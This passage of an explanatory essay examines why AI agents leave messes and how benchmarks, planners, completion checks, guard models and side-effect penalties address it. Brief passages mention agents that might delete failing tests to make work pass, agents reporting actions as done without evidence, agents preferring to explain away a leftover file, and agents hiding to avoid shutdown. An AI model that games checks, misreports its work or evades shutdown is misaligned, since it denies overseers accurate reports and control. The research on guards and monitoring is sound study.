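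A newer experiment on a different mistake suggests why extra thinking helps only in some cases. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) varied whether the instructions said that each step should happen only once. Without that rule, agents tended to treat a second request for a finished step as a new order and do the work again. These are Qwen3-235B's scores when it had only the raw transcript of its work (higher is better).

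| | Instructions don't give the rule | Instructions give the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 0.27 and 0.34 | 0.38 and 0.50 |
| With reasoning | 0.29 and 0.28 | 0.63 to 0.82 |

Reasoning made a large difference when the instructions contained the rule, but almost none when they didn't. This is roughly what one would expect if lacking a rule and failing to apply it are separate problems. Reasoning helps an agent keep track of what it has done, but it doesn't reveal what the user wanted. Without the rule, it can even make results worse. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 0.69 to 0.38 when it reasoned without the rule, perhaps because reasoning made it more certain of a wrong reading of the request.

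The phone scenarios give limited support to this. Their requirements were always unstated, and extra reasoning raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about one and a half percentage points. Other models gained nothing or did slightly worse. If clean-up follows the same pattern, longer reasoning should help models remember to stop a server when the instructions mention it, but do little to help them guess that they should when the instructions don't. This is an extrapolation, because doing a step twice is a different mistake from leaving one out.

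### Do agents forget in the way that people do?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might have picked up people's habits of omission. If they have, we can use the experiments on people to predict fairly specifically when models should omit things.

| Finding in people | Prediction for AI agents | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| They are prone to miss a step that comes after the main goal | Agents do worse on "after" steps than on "before" steps | Contradicted in household tasks |
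| A screen that looks finished draws them away from the last step | Agents stop at a visible sign of success | Supported by records of runs, but not by an experiment |
| A prominent cue just as the step falls due reduces omissions | A prompt at the end of the job improves clean-up | Untested separately from stating the rule |
| A memory load makes omissions more common | Agents with more to keep track of clean up less | Untested |
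| An interruption just before the last step does more harm than an earlier one | The same | Untested |
| Practice makes omissions rarer without ending them | Training on a clean-up step has the same effect | Untested |

When given the general reminder, every model in the IS-Bench table did far better on "after" conditions than on "before" conditions. If agents had simply inherited the human tendency to leave out whatever comes last, they should have done worse on the "after" conditions.

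The comparison doesn't isolate the human effect, though. "After" means after the risky action, not the main goal, so an agent that turns off the stove while still holding the kettle gets full credit. The agent also has until the end of the run to take an "after" step, whereas it can fail a "before" condition by acting a moment too soon. Some of the "before" hazards, such as a bottle of oil that the designers had put on the stove, were already in the room, so the agent had to spot them in the pictures.

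Lu and colleagues propose a further reason, which is that the agent received a written list of its past actions at every step. If the list includes turning on the stove, the agent can work out that it should turn the stove off. In support of this, adding a written description of the room improved scores on "before" conditions more than on "after" conditions. The person at the photocopier has no such list. The IS-Bench tasks take only 2 to 15 steps, and the agents' advantage may be smaller in long jobs, where the relevant entry could be thousands of lines back.

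**Signs of completion.** Gao and colleagues read records of their agents' runs and found a common mechanism, in which agents stopped at a visible success signal without checking what remained. Some agents repairing the data-sharing service stopped when they saw the label "approved" and never examined the key that the label was supposed to certify. In storage repairs, agents stopped once the system's reported health improved. The shelter counter in ASIWorld fits the same description. These are interpretations of existing runs. Testing the idea would require varying the signal, for instance by running the same game with a counter that goes up to 38 and includes the lock.

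ASIWorld also shows that agents respond to problems that the game signals. Every system whose character began to starve eventually found food, and every builder whose chosen site the game rejected eventually found a valid one, though some were slow and one system ran into 468 rejections along the way. Where nothing prompted them, agents prepared much less thoroughly, and 12 of the 14 filled at most two of their character's five equipment slots. Like empty equipment slots, most leftovers, such as a stray test script or an open cupboard door, produce no error message, so an agent that relies on errors to identify remaining work will miss them.

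Spelling out the conditions in IS-Bench both told the agents the rule and reminded them of it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a reminder. A better test would put the rule in every agent's instructions, then repeat it for half of them just before they finish. If that half did better, it would mean that the others had known the rule but forgotten it.

People hold a pending step in a small memory that fades. An agent usually has its instructions in view throughout, so they don't fade, although the model may still fail to use them. The agent's record of its own actions is easier to lose. In DevicesWorld, four of the five systems saw only their last ten steps, while their runs averaged 22 to 34. A limit like this matters more for tidying than for the main task, because the request still lists the spreadsheet and the text message but not the cupboard that the agent opened at step three. Nobody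 varied the length of the history, so its effect on clean-up is unknown.

There is no sign in the shelter results that longer work leads to more forgetting. The three systems that fitted the lock took 1,935, 10,532 and 14,607 actions over the whole game, and the two that left it out took 2,637 and 18,439. With only five cases, a real effect could easily be missed, and these totals also include everything else the characters did.

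**Interruption.** None of these benchmarks deliberately interrupts an agent just before a clean-up step. ASIWorld sent all its agents a short prompt to continue at fixed intervals, but Lin and colleagues didn't examine whether the timing mattered. The doughnut experiment would be easy to copy. A researcher could send an unrelated request either halfway through a repair or just after the tests pass, and count how often the agent goes back to stop the server. An agent that rereads its whole history should do equally well in both cases. But the timing may well matter, because the behaviour of the agents that mistook a repeated request for a new order suggests that the latest message can strongly influence what an agent does.

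**Practice.** Players of the Phaser game left the Tracker on less often in later sessions. Agents in these tests mostly had no such chance to improve. Each InfraBench attempt started with a freshly built system and an agent that had no experience of the previous attempt, so making three attempts at a job gave the agent no practice. The closest equivalent to practice is the model's training, which none of these studies varied.

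Training may well give agents little experience of the problems their own mess causes. Benchmarks usually reset everything between runs, as InfraBench and DevicesWorld do, so that one run doesn't affect the next. If training environments do the same, an agent never has to work in a folder full of old scratch files or find that a server it left running is blocking the port it needs. People learn to clean up partly by running into problems like these.

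## Can the clean-up be written into the goal?

A planner asked to make tea leaves the stove on because its goal doesn't mention the stove. The user could add the stove to the goal, but users don't want to specify the state of the kitchen every time they ask for tea. Weld and Etzioni avoid this repetition with "dont-disturb" and "restore" instructions, which the user gives once and the agent applies to every later task.

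### Standing orders for a tidy planner

Each order applies to a condition, which may contain variables, so restore(compressed(f)) covers every file f on a computer. "Dont-disturb" protects the condition throughout the task, while "restore" requires it to hold again only at the end, unless the goal requires the opposite.

In the kitchen, "dont-disturb" covers the unbroken vase, and "restore" covers the closed cupboard, the unlit stove and the milk in the fridge. Without the exception in "restore", a standing order to keep cups in the cupboard would make the robot put the tea away again. The order doesn't apply to this cup because the goal places it on the table.

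Both orders forbid only new damage. An agent that does nothing obeys any number of them, so a user can keep adding orders without creating a contradiction. The orders can still conflict with a task, so Weld and Etzioni rank "dont-disturb" above the user's request and the request above "restore". An agent should therefore refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable files, but it should go ahead with a job that it can do only by leaving a file uncompressed.

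To enforce "dont-disturb", the planner checks every effect of an action before adding the action to its plan. If an effect threatens a protected condition, it has four options:

- **Disavow:** the effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing that matters.
- **Confront:** the effect happens only in certain circumstances, and the planner makes sure they don't arise.
- **Evade:** the planner makes something else true that keeps the protected condition satisfied.
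- **Refuse:** the planner drops the action and looks for another.

In Weld and Etzioni's example, a program must bring disk use below 90% without deleting any file that has no copy on tape. It considers deleting a paper that hasn't been copied. It can't disavow the effect, because the file exists, and it can't avoid the circumstances in which deletion removes a file, because deletion always does. It can evade the problem by copying the paper to tape first, or refuse and look for something else to delete.

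"Restore" works differently, because the planner can break the condition and mend it later. For the tea, the procedure is:

1. Plan the tea without considering tidiness. The result is the ten-step plan that leaves all three messes.
2. Compare each action's effects with the standing orders. Opening the cupboard breaks "cupboard closed", which was true at the start, so the planner adds "cupboard closed" to its goals. The stove and the milk each add another.
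3. Extend the plan to meet the new goals, which brings it to 13 steps.
4. Check the added steps too, since cleaning can make a mess. Wiping a counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor, and the planner then has to sweep the floor or catch the crumbs.
5. If a clean-up goal turns out to be unreachable, abandon that one and try the next.

The argument for deleting the three restoration steps no longer works, because each now achieves part of the goal. The user didn't have to list them, because the planner worked them out from its own actions. If it had taken a clean cup from the draining rack instead, it would not have added a goal about the cupboard.

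Planning first and tidying second can go wrong, though. Suppose the robot can light the stove with a built-in igniter or a match, and it has been told to restore any match it uses to its unused state. The first phase ignores that order and may choose the match, which the second phase can't unburn. Letting the planner return to its earlier choices would solve this, but Weld and Etzioni warn that it could mean searching through every way of making tea. They report that the problem didn't arise in the cases they investigated. Most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, and clean-up jobs seldom interfere with each other. Under those conditions, the extra planning grows only in proportion to the length of the plan.

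They also assumed that the agent knows the whole initial state, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action comes with a full list of its effects. None of these assumptions would hold for a robot in a family kitchen.

### "Whenever the robot opens the cupboard, it later closes it"

A designer can also state the duty as a rule about the order of events. *Temporal logic* extends ordinary logic with operators such as G, for "always", and F, for "eventually". The cupboard rule becomes

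G(robot opens cupboard → F cupboard closed)

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses household safety rules this way, including one that requires a lit stove to be turned off eventually.

A rule that the agent must "eventually" close the cupboard is weak if time never runs out, because the agent can always close it later. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) sets out a version of the logic for finite sequences, in which whatever must eventually happen has to happen by the last state. Under this version, a plan that ends with the cupboard open breaks the rule, no matter how quickly it delivers the tea.

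| What the plan must satisfy | Steps in the shortest plan | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tea on the table | 10 | Open cupboard, lit stove, milk on the counter |
| Tea, and the cupboard rule | 11 | Lit stove, milk on the counter |
| Tea, and the cupboard and stove rules | 12 | Milk on the counter |
| Tea, and all three rules | 13 | None of these |

In this kitchen, the cupboard rule achieves no more than adding "cupboard closed" to the goal state would. But if someone had already left the cupboard open, the robot would close it under the longer goal state and leave it open under the rule.

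Temporal rules can also constrain what an agent does during a task, which a goal state can't. A robot could obey the stove rule even if it carried the tea upstairs and chatted for an hour before coming back to turn off the flame. A stricter rule would use the operator U ("until") to require the robot to stay in the kitchen from when it lights the stove until the stove is off. A rule with a time limit, such as ten minutes, needs a richer logic. Zhan and colleagues leave such rules out because current household simulators don't keep time accurately enough to check them.

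Planners have been able to accept conditions of this kind for years. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) describes PDDL3.0, a planning language from the 2006 international planning competition. The language lets designers impose conditions on the whole sequence of states, either as strict requirements or as preferences that the planner may override.

The wording of a rule still needs care. *Response Property Pattern*, a reference page on rules in which one event must follow another, points out that one later event can satisfy the rule for several earlier ones. For example, an agent that starts two servers and then stops one has obeyed the rule "whenever the agent starts a server, it later stops a server". The rule has to require the agent to stop the *same* server it started.

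People usually state rules in English, and a language model may make mistakes when translating them into logical formulas. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, the share of formulas logically equivalent to the correct ones was 84.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. A planner would follow a mistranslated rule just as it would a correct one.

### Creating the duty together with the change

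Programmers face a similar problem whenever their code opens a file or connects to a database. Many languages let them write the closing step next to the opening step. For the cupboard, it would look like this:

```
open(cupboard)
try:
    take(cup)
finally:
    close(cupboard)
```

The program runs the last line whether or not the robot manages to take the cup. The programmer had to think of the cupboard only once, when writing the line that opens it, and nothing has to keep track of it while the program runs.

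A database *transaction* groups several changes so that the database keeps either all of them or none. If something fails partway through, the database cancels the whole group. This prevents half-finished work, but it doesn't clean up what a successful task leaves behind. If an agent's task ran as a transaction and succeeded, a cupboard left open along the way would stay open.

The "finally" block helps only if the programmer writes it. *Exception-Handling Bugs in Java* reports over 1,200 bugs in 4 million lines of code in which a program dealing with an error failed to release something it was using or to restore a condition it relied on. Programmers could have avoided many of these bugs with "finally" blocks, which Java already had.

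The paper proposes a *compensation stack* to track such obligations while the program runs. Each time the program makes a change that it will have to reverse, it adds the reversing action to the top of a stack, and later it runs the actions from the top down. For the tea, the program would add "turn off the stove", then "close the cupboard", then "put the milk back". It would then put the milk back first and turn off the stove last, so a designer who wanted to prevent fires would have the stove's entry run as soon as the water has boiled.

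An AI agent could use the same device. The tool that starts a web server could put "stop this server" on a stack, and the software around the model could run the stack when the agent finishes. The clean-up would happen even if the model had lost track of the server or never treated it as important. The stack would need an exception like the one in "restore", because users sometimes ask for a running server. The larger obstacle is that coding agents do much of their work through a general command line. A command that runs tests may also create undeclared files, and no tool would have put their removal on the stack.

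### Instructions and completion conditions for coding agents

Developers mostly use ordinary English to tell coding agents to clean up after themselves. Anthropic's current prompting guide has a sentence about deleting temporary files that also appeared, almost word for word, in Anthropic's guide for its much older Claude 4 models. This suggests that models still leave files behind, though neither guide gives figures for how often they do or how much the sentence helps. The sentence covers only files and scripts, so it doesn't apply to a server left running in the background.

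*Cleanup & Hygiene* recommends making clean-up part of the definition of done, with passes after each step, after the task and periodically across the whole project. Its checklist covers debugging statements, unused imports and outdated documentation. It also includes making sure that all tests pass, and a careless agent could do damage by deleting the failing ones, which is the quickest way to meet that requirement. The guide warns against removing failing tests without permission.

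For long jobs, Anthropic advises developers to have the model work through a to-do list and record the status of each test in a file. The model can then continue after its *context window*, the text it can take into account at once, fills up and is cleared. If the list included a clean-up step, the model would still be able to find it then.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also separate doing the work from deciding that it is finished. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user types /goal followed by a completion condition of up to 4,000 characters. Each time Claude finishes a turn, a smaller model receives the condition and the conversation so far, and returns one of three verdicts with a reason:

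- **Not yet met:** Claude starts another turn, using the reason as guidance.
- **Met:** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible:** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed.

The documentation recommends specifying a measurable end state, how to prove it has been reached, and anything that must not change. A condition that includes clean-up might be that all tests pass, no temporary files remain and nothing is listening on port 8000.

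The smaller model can't run commands or open files. It judges only what Claude's work has brought into the conversation, so the condition should name a check whose output will appear there. One of Anthropic's examples is "git status is clean". The git status command lists new and altered files in a project tracked with Git, a program that records changes. But it normally leaves out files that Git has been set to ignore, and it doesn't check servers. If Git is set to ignore files ending in .tmp, the project would pass with a hundred of them in the folder.

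Another part of the design may catch stray servers by accident. If a background command is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones the verdict, so an agent that started a server this way can't have its goal approved until the server stops. After 30 minutes, a check-in becomes due, in which Claude Code lists the running tasks and asks Claude to fix or stop any that are stuck.

Products differ on who decides that the work is done. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's agent decides for itself unless users add their own evaluator, and that Google's development kit supports a separate judge but developers must build it themselves. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told the outlet that a separate judge works best for jobs with a verifiable end state, such as clearing a backlog. Much clean-up fits that description, because it is easier to check for a stray file or an open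 port than for good design.

### A model that looks for missing steps

A completion condition covers only what its writer thought of. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (October 2026), Feng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can work out the missing steps itself. They studied *guard models*, which monitor an agent's behaviour for safety and mostly look for forbidden actions, such as sending a secret key to a stranger. Feng and colleagues wanted them to find *obligations* too, which are safety-critical actions that the agent should have taken but didn't. For example, an agent that has used a secret key legitimately may still have to delete its copy.

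Such omissions were common in their preliminary study. Among coding runs by the model GLM-5.3 that produced working software, 56.9% left an obligation unmet and 30.0% included a forbidden action.

In their benchmark, ObligationBench, a guard model receives the user's request and the full record of an agent's run, and must list the unfulfilled obligations. They collected 5,684 runs by four models on programming and command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out candidates and drafted the answers, and two experienced engineers corrected them. The final set has 120 runs with a total of 339 unfulfilled obligations and 120 runs with none. The engineers initially agreed on the complete list for 82.2% of the runs, so even experts sometimes disagree about what an agent still has to do.

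Feng and colleagues also trained their own guard, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 synthetic examples, starting from the small model Qwen3-8B. They compared it with 14 existing models, five of which appear below. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Listed obligations that were correct | True obligations found | Runs with a perfect list | Clean runs recognised as clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObligationGuard | 83.0 | 57.5 | 21.7 | 89.2 |
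| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5 | 49.0 | 9.2 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.6 | 47.8 | 9.2 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.1 | 32.2 | 10.0 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.5 | 15.3 | 0.8 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 40.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 83.3 |

The general models were usually right about the obligations they listed, but they missed at least half of the actual obligations. Qwen3Guard, a model built for safety monitoring, missed nearly all of them. Llama Guard 3, another existing guard model, never reported any.

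Across five of the general models, the share of obligations found fell from 42.8% when the first obligation arose at most four actions before the end of the run to 25.5% when it arose more than sixteen actions before. The share also fell from 58.3% in runs with one obligation to 23.6% in runs with five. Longer runs may be harder for other reasons too, but these results are a reason to record each obligation when the agent creates it rather than search for it at the end.

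ObligationGuard may have had an advantage on this benchmark because the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote its training examples, drafted the benchmark's answers and judged whether the guards' lists matched those answers. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the result with software tests. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B attempted 186 coding tasks. When it first tried to stop, it received either no advice, a request to recheck its work for safety problems, or a guard model's list of obligations.

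| Advice when the agent tried to stop | Working solutions | Working and secure solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 6.5% |
| General request to recheck | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| List from Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| List from ObligationGuard | 26.9% | 15.1% |

A general request to recheck raised the number of tasks solved securely from 12 to 15, while ObligationGuard's lists raised it to 28. The small gain from the general request suggests that the agent had not simply forgotten steps it knew about. As with the household tasks in IS-Bench, naming the step helped much more than asking the agent to be careful.

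Some obligations in this research are leftovers, such as a decrypted backup that later jobs could read. Others are unfinished work, such as a login feature that never rejects expired sessions. Feng and colleagues sort obligations by the harm they could cause, so their scores don't show how well a guard finds leftovers in particular. A harmless test script left behind wouldn't count as an obligation.

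### Chores that nobody listed

General rules are one way to address the incompleteness of lists. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models without measurable loss on its coding evaluations, and concluded that it had been overconstraining the agent. This suggests that capable models need fewer specific instructions to write good code, but it is weaker evidence about tidiness, because an evaluation that checks only whether the code works wouldn't detect a leftover file.

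The most general rule would be to leave everything as the agent found it, except what the goal requires. Applied literally, this rule is too strict. A robot that boiled more water than it needed would have to pour the rest away because the kettle had been empty, even though nobody cares whether it does. Weld and Etzioni avoid this by having someone choose which conditions to protect, but then the user is writing a list again, though a much shorter one.

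Another reply is to generate the clean-up duties from a log of what the agent did. Weld and Etzioni's planner does something similar, but works from planned actions. The software around a language model could record each change as it happens, along with the old value. That would help with the phone settings that agents changed without first checking them. The log would still miss undeclared effects, such as the files a test run creates. Comparing the files and active processes before and after the task would reveal those, but wouldn't show whether the agent or a colleague working at the same time had caused them.

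Weld and Etzioni also considered having the agent clean up after other people. They saw that the agent might undo something a person wanted, or start tidying while that person was still working.

### Checking the kitchen instead of the report

An agent can report that it turned off the stove when it only sent the command. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei system for agents that control devices, requires evidence of an action's effect before the step counts as done. In the paper's example, an agent has to put an object in a cabinet and close the door. Until an observation confirms that the object is inside, the step stays open, even if the placing action returned a "success" message or the agent changes its plan. The system won't let the agent close the door while that step is open.

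In a controlled test, the system completed all 14 conditions that were meant to be completable, without issuing a forbidden command. The test was small and run by the system's own developers, but it shows that the system can follow the rule and still finish its work. Someone must first describe each device, including what counts as evidence that it has done its job.

Even a strong model is unreliable when it judges from a written record. Zhan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to review simulated household runs. It recognised 95% of the safe runs, but for nearly 83% of the unsafe ones it either called the run safe or identified the wrong problem. They then compared its feedback with feedback from a program that checked the simulator's states against temporal rules. The program's feedback improved an agent's safety score by 10.8%, while the model's improved it by 5.2%. Task success rose by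 a similar amount with either.

The program had an advantage it wouldn't have in a real kitchen, because a simulator tracks whether the stove is on. Software projects are closer to the simulator. Anthropic's documentation describes a *Stop hook*, which can run a script whenever the agent tries to finish. The script can list the files and the open ports itself, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

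A check on the actual state still needs a precise condition. A robot that threw the milk away would satisfy "nothing on the counter" but not "milk in the fridge".

### What tidiness costs the task

Extra conditions give the agent more to do and more ways to fail. The tidy tea plan is 30% longer than the untidy one. Spelling out the safety conditions in IS-Bench lowered GPT-4o's task completion by five points. In the coding experiment by Feng and colleagues, ObligationGuard's advice fixed two failing solutions and broke three working ones, a net loss of one working solution in 186. Most of its benefit came from making 16 working but insecure solutions secure, which seems worth that loss.

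The problem could be much worse if an impossible chore can block the whole task. Weld and Etzioni's planner drops a clean-up goal that it can't reach and still makes the tea. A single /goal condition that covers both the repair and the clean-up doesn't rank one above the other. If one temporary file is locked and Claude can't delete it, the judge may declare the condition impossible, and Claude Code will record a failure even though the bug is fixed. The user can prevent this by accepting either a deleted file or an explanation of why it is still there, but an agent may find it easier to write the explanation than to delete the file.

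## Do penalties for side effects make an agent tidy up?

Standing orders, temporal rules and completion conditions all require someone to mention the cupboard, or at least to write a rule that covers it. A *side-effect penalty* removes that need by reducing the agent's reward whenever it changes its surroundings. The reward for the task then has to outweigh the penalty for the changes that the task requires. Such a penalty can stop a robot from breaking a vase that its designer never thought of. It does much less to get a cupboard closed, and the version that researchers came to prefer penalizes the robot for closing it.

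### Reward minus a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward and s is the state that the agent's action leads to. The *baseline* s′ is the state to compare it with, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty.

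A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so the reward for the omelette has to outweigh the penalty for breaking them. But the penalty for breaking a vase should outweigh the few seconds the robot saves by walking through it. A strict ban on irreversible changes would be simpler, but it would prevent the robot from making an omelette no matter how much the user wanted one.

Most of this research uses one of three baselines:

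- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction from the start:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at all.
- **Inaction at each step**, or *stepwise inaction*: the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

In a kitchen where nothing changes by itself, the starting state is the same as the state that would result if the agent did nothing from the start. The two differ if a clock is running or someone else is cooking.

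### Measuring lost options

The simplest way to measure deviation is to count the facts that have changed, but that treats a moved chair like a smashed one. Krakovna and colleagues look instead at what the agent could still bring about. In a world without chance events, they define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = γᴺ

where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, the reachability is 0.

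A designer could penalise the agent for making the baseline state hard to get back to. That penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so a robot that had broken one vase could break a hundred more at no extra cost. *Relative reachability* avoids this by considering every state x in the set S of possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

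*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns how much reward it could earn from each. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could go on to earn from function i after that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

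R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where λ is the weight and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a proportion of what the agent could have achieved by waiting.

The reasoning is that a harmful change usually gets in the way of many goals at once. Paint spilled on a factory floor interferes with every task that needs a clean floor, including tasks nobody has yet given the robot. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue randomly chosen goals will therefore tend to keep its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have specified.

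Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses, for a reason unrelated to tidiness. An agent that hides to avoid being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage hiding.

*Relative reachability* and *attainable utility preservation* both measure what the agent can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the options the second method protects are the agent's own. A cupboard door left open may annoy the person who bumps into it, but it barely affects the robot's options.

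### A cupboard and a vase

Suppose the world contains only the cupboard, which is either closed or open, and opening or closing it takes one step. Each step multiplies reachability by 0.9. The robot has opened the cupboard, and the baseline is the starting state.

In the baseline, the cupboard was already closed, so the closed state had a reachability of 1. That state is now one step away, so its reachability is 0.9, a loss of 0.1. The open state has become easier to reach, so its loss counts as zero. The average loss is 0.05.

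Breaking a vase lowers the reachability of the whole vase from 1 to 0. The average loss is 0.5, ten times the score for the cupboard.

Once the robot has opened the cupboard, the stepwise baseline is an open cupboard, because doing nothing would leave it open. The robot therefore gets no penalty for leaving it open. If the robot closes it, the open state is one step away, and the robot gets a penalty of 0.05.

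| What the robot does in this step | Penalty against the starting state | Penalty against stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the cupboard | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leaves it open | 0.05 | 0 |
| Closes it | 0 | 0.05 |
| Breaks the vase | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leaves the pieces on the floor | 0.5 | 0 |

With the starting state as the baseline, the robot receives a penalty at every step until it closes the cupboard, so tidying up can be worthwhile. With stepwise inaction as the baseline, the robot receives a total penalty of 0.10 if it opens and closes the cupboard, but only 0.05 if it opens the cupboard and leaves it open. The robot has the same reason not to break the vase under both baselines.

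Without discounting (γ = 1), leaving the cupboard open incurs no penalty under any baseline, because the robot can still close it. Breaking the vase still incurs a penalty of 0.5. Penalties for lost options are therefore better at discouraging the robot from breaking vases than at getting it to close cupboards. With discounting, whether the robot gains anything by closing a cupboard depends on the baseline.

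Attainable utility preservation has the same bias. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a limit on how much a reversible change can matter. If the agent can get from each of two states to the other in k steps, the most reward it can earn from any function differs between them by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

provided the function gives between 0 and 1 per step. At the discount factor of 0.97 that they used in their experiments, the limit is 1 for a cupboard that the robot can open or close in one step. For a change that it can never reverse, the limit is about 33. They regard the light treatment of reversible changes as a strength, since it lets an agent push crates around while it works. It also means that the agent loses little by leaving the crates where they are.

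### Taking the tea away again

Using the starting state as the baseline gives the robot a reason to close the cupboard, but also a reason to undo its task, because the cup was in the cupboard at the start too. If the robot earns its reward at the moment it serves the tea and then carries on acting, it receives a small penalty at every step while the cup is on the table. It can end that penalty by taking the tea away and putting the cup back.

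Acting to cancel an earlier effect is called *offsetting*. The user wants the agent to do this for the cupboard but not for the tea, and the penalty applies to both in the same way.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated world to show a harmful kind of tidying up. A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt. The side-effect penalty compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The vase would have broken, so the agent loses reward at every step that the vase is intact. The agent collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt.

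The starting-state baseline works well there, because the vase was whole at the start. But it causes a different problem, called *interference*, when other people are around. In another simulated world, a belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent's only task is to reach a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent takes the plate off the belt. In a kitchen, a robot with this penalty might stop someone else from finishing the milk.

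The stepwise baseline prevents both kinds of behaviour. It ignores changes that would have happened anyway, and it penalises each change only once. The agent therefore can't reduce its penalty by undoing a change, even one it should undo.

### The open door

Two years later, Krakovna described this difficulty in the forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, signed Vika (2020). At the time, researchers generally considered the stepwise baseline the best available. In one of the post's examples, an agent that has to go to the store opens the front door to leave. The open door immediately becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no incentive to close it, even though strangers could walk in.

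Offsetting an effect is undesirable if the effect was part of the task, as with the vase, but desirable if it wasn't, as with the open door. A baseline can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it is what happens by default, which may be good or bad.

Delayed effects make the problem worse. When the robot takes the milk out of the fridge, the simple stepwise penalty is small because the milk is still fresh and one step from where it belongs. When the milk later spoils, the robot gets no penalty for it, because with the milk already out, doing nothing would also have let it spoil.

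The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The agent makes one prediction from the actual state and another from the baseline, then compares them. If the milk is on the counter, the first prediction ends in spoiled milk, while the second doesn't because the milk is in the fridge in the baseline. The robot therefore incurs the penalty for spoiled milk as soon as it takes the bottle out, which gives it a good reason not to do so needlessly.

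If the recipe needs milk, though, the robot has already incurred the penalty, which is the same whether or not it later puts the bottle back. Attainable utility preservation would even penalize the robot for putting the bottle back. Doing nothing now leads to spoiled milk and acting leads to fresh milk, so a penalty on all differences counts saving the milk as a large effect. Relative reachability ignores the gain, so it gives the robot no credit for saving the milk either.

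Vika gives a similar example with a car. Once the car is moving, the default outcome is that it rolls through a red light and hits a pedestrian. The agent was penalized for that predicted accident when it accelerated, so it has no further reason to brake.

One of the two solutions the post proposes is to go back to comparing the world with inaction from the start, and to change the task reward so that the agent earns it for as long as the task stays done. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for every step that the tea is on the table. Taking away the cup would reduce the penalty by 0.05β per step but lose the whole point, so the robot leaves the cup there if the weight β is below 20. Closing the cupboard reduces the penalty by the same amount and loses no reward. The change therefore separates the two kinds of offsetting correctly. It also works for the milk, since inaction from the start would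 have left fresh milk in the fridge. But it works only if the robot goes on acting and earning reward after it has served the tea.

The other proposal is for tasks that give rewards only at certain moments. Each time the agent earns a reward, the baseline resets to the state at that moment. The vase then stays off the belt, because its new position has become the default. But if the cupboard is still open when the robot serves the tea, the open cupboard also becomes the default, and the robot is penalized for closing it. Only tidying before serving would reduce the penalty, and that would delay the tea.

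### Tests in small simulated worlds

The experiments on these penalties date mainly from 2018 to 2020 and used small learning agents. Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents for 10,000 episodes in each world and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. They scored behaviour on a scale where 1 is the best possible and 0 is the unsafe behaviour that each world was designed to provoke. In the third world listed below, the agent has to push a box aside, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The results are for relative reachability with discounting.

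| World | Unsafe behaviour | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | Takes the customer's food | 0.8 | 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Vase on a belt | Saves the vase, then puts it back | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box near a corner | Pushes the box into the corner | 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

The penalty can work, since in the box world it changed the agent's route without anyone mentioning the box. In the other two worlds, an agent with no penalty already behaved well most of the time, and a penalty with a badly chosen baseline caused the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

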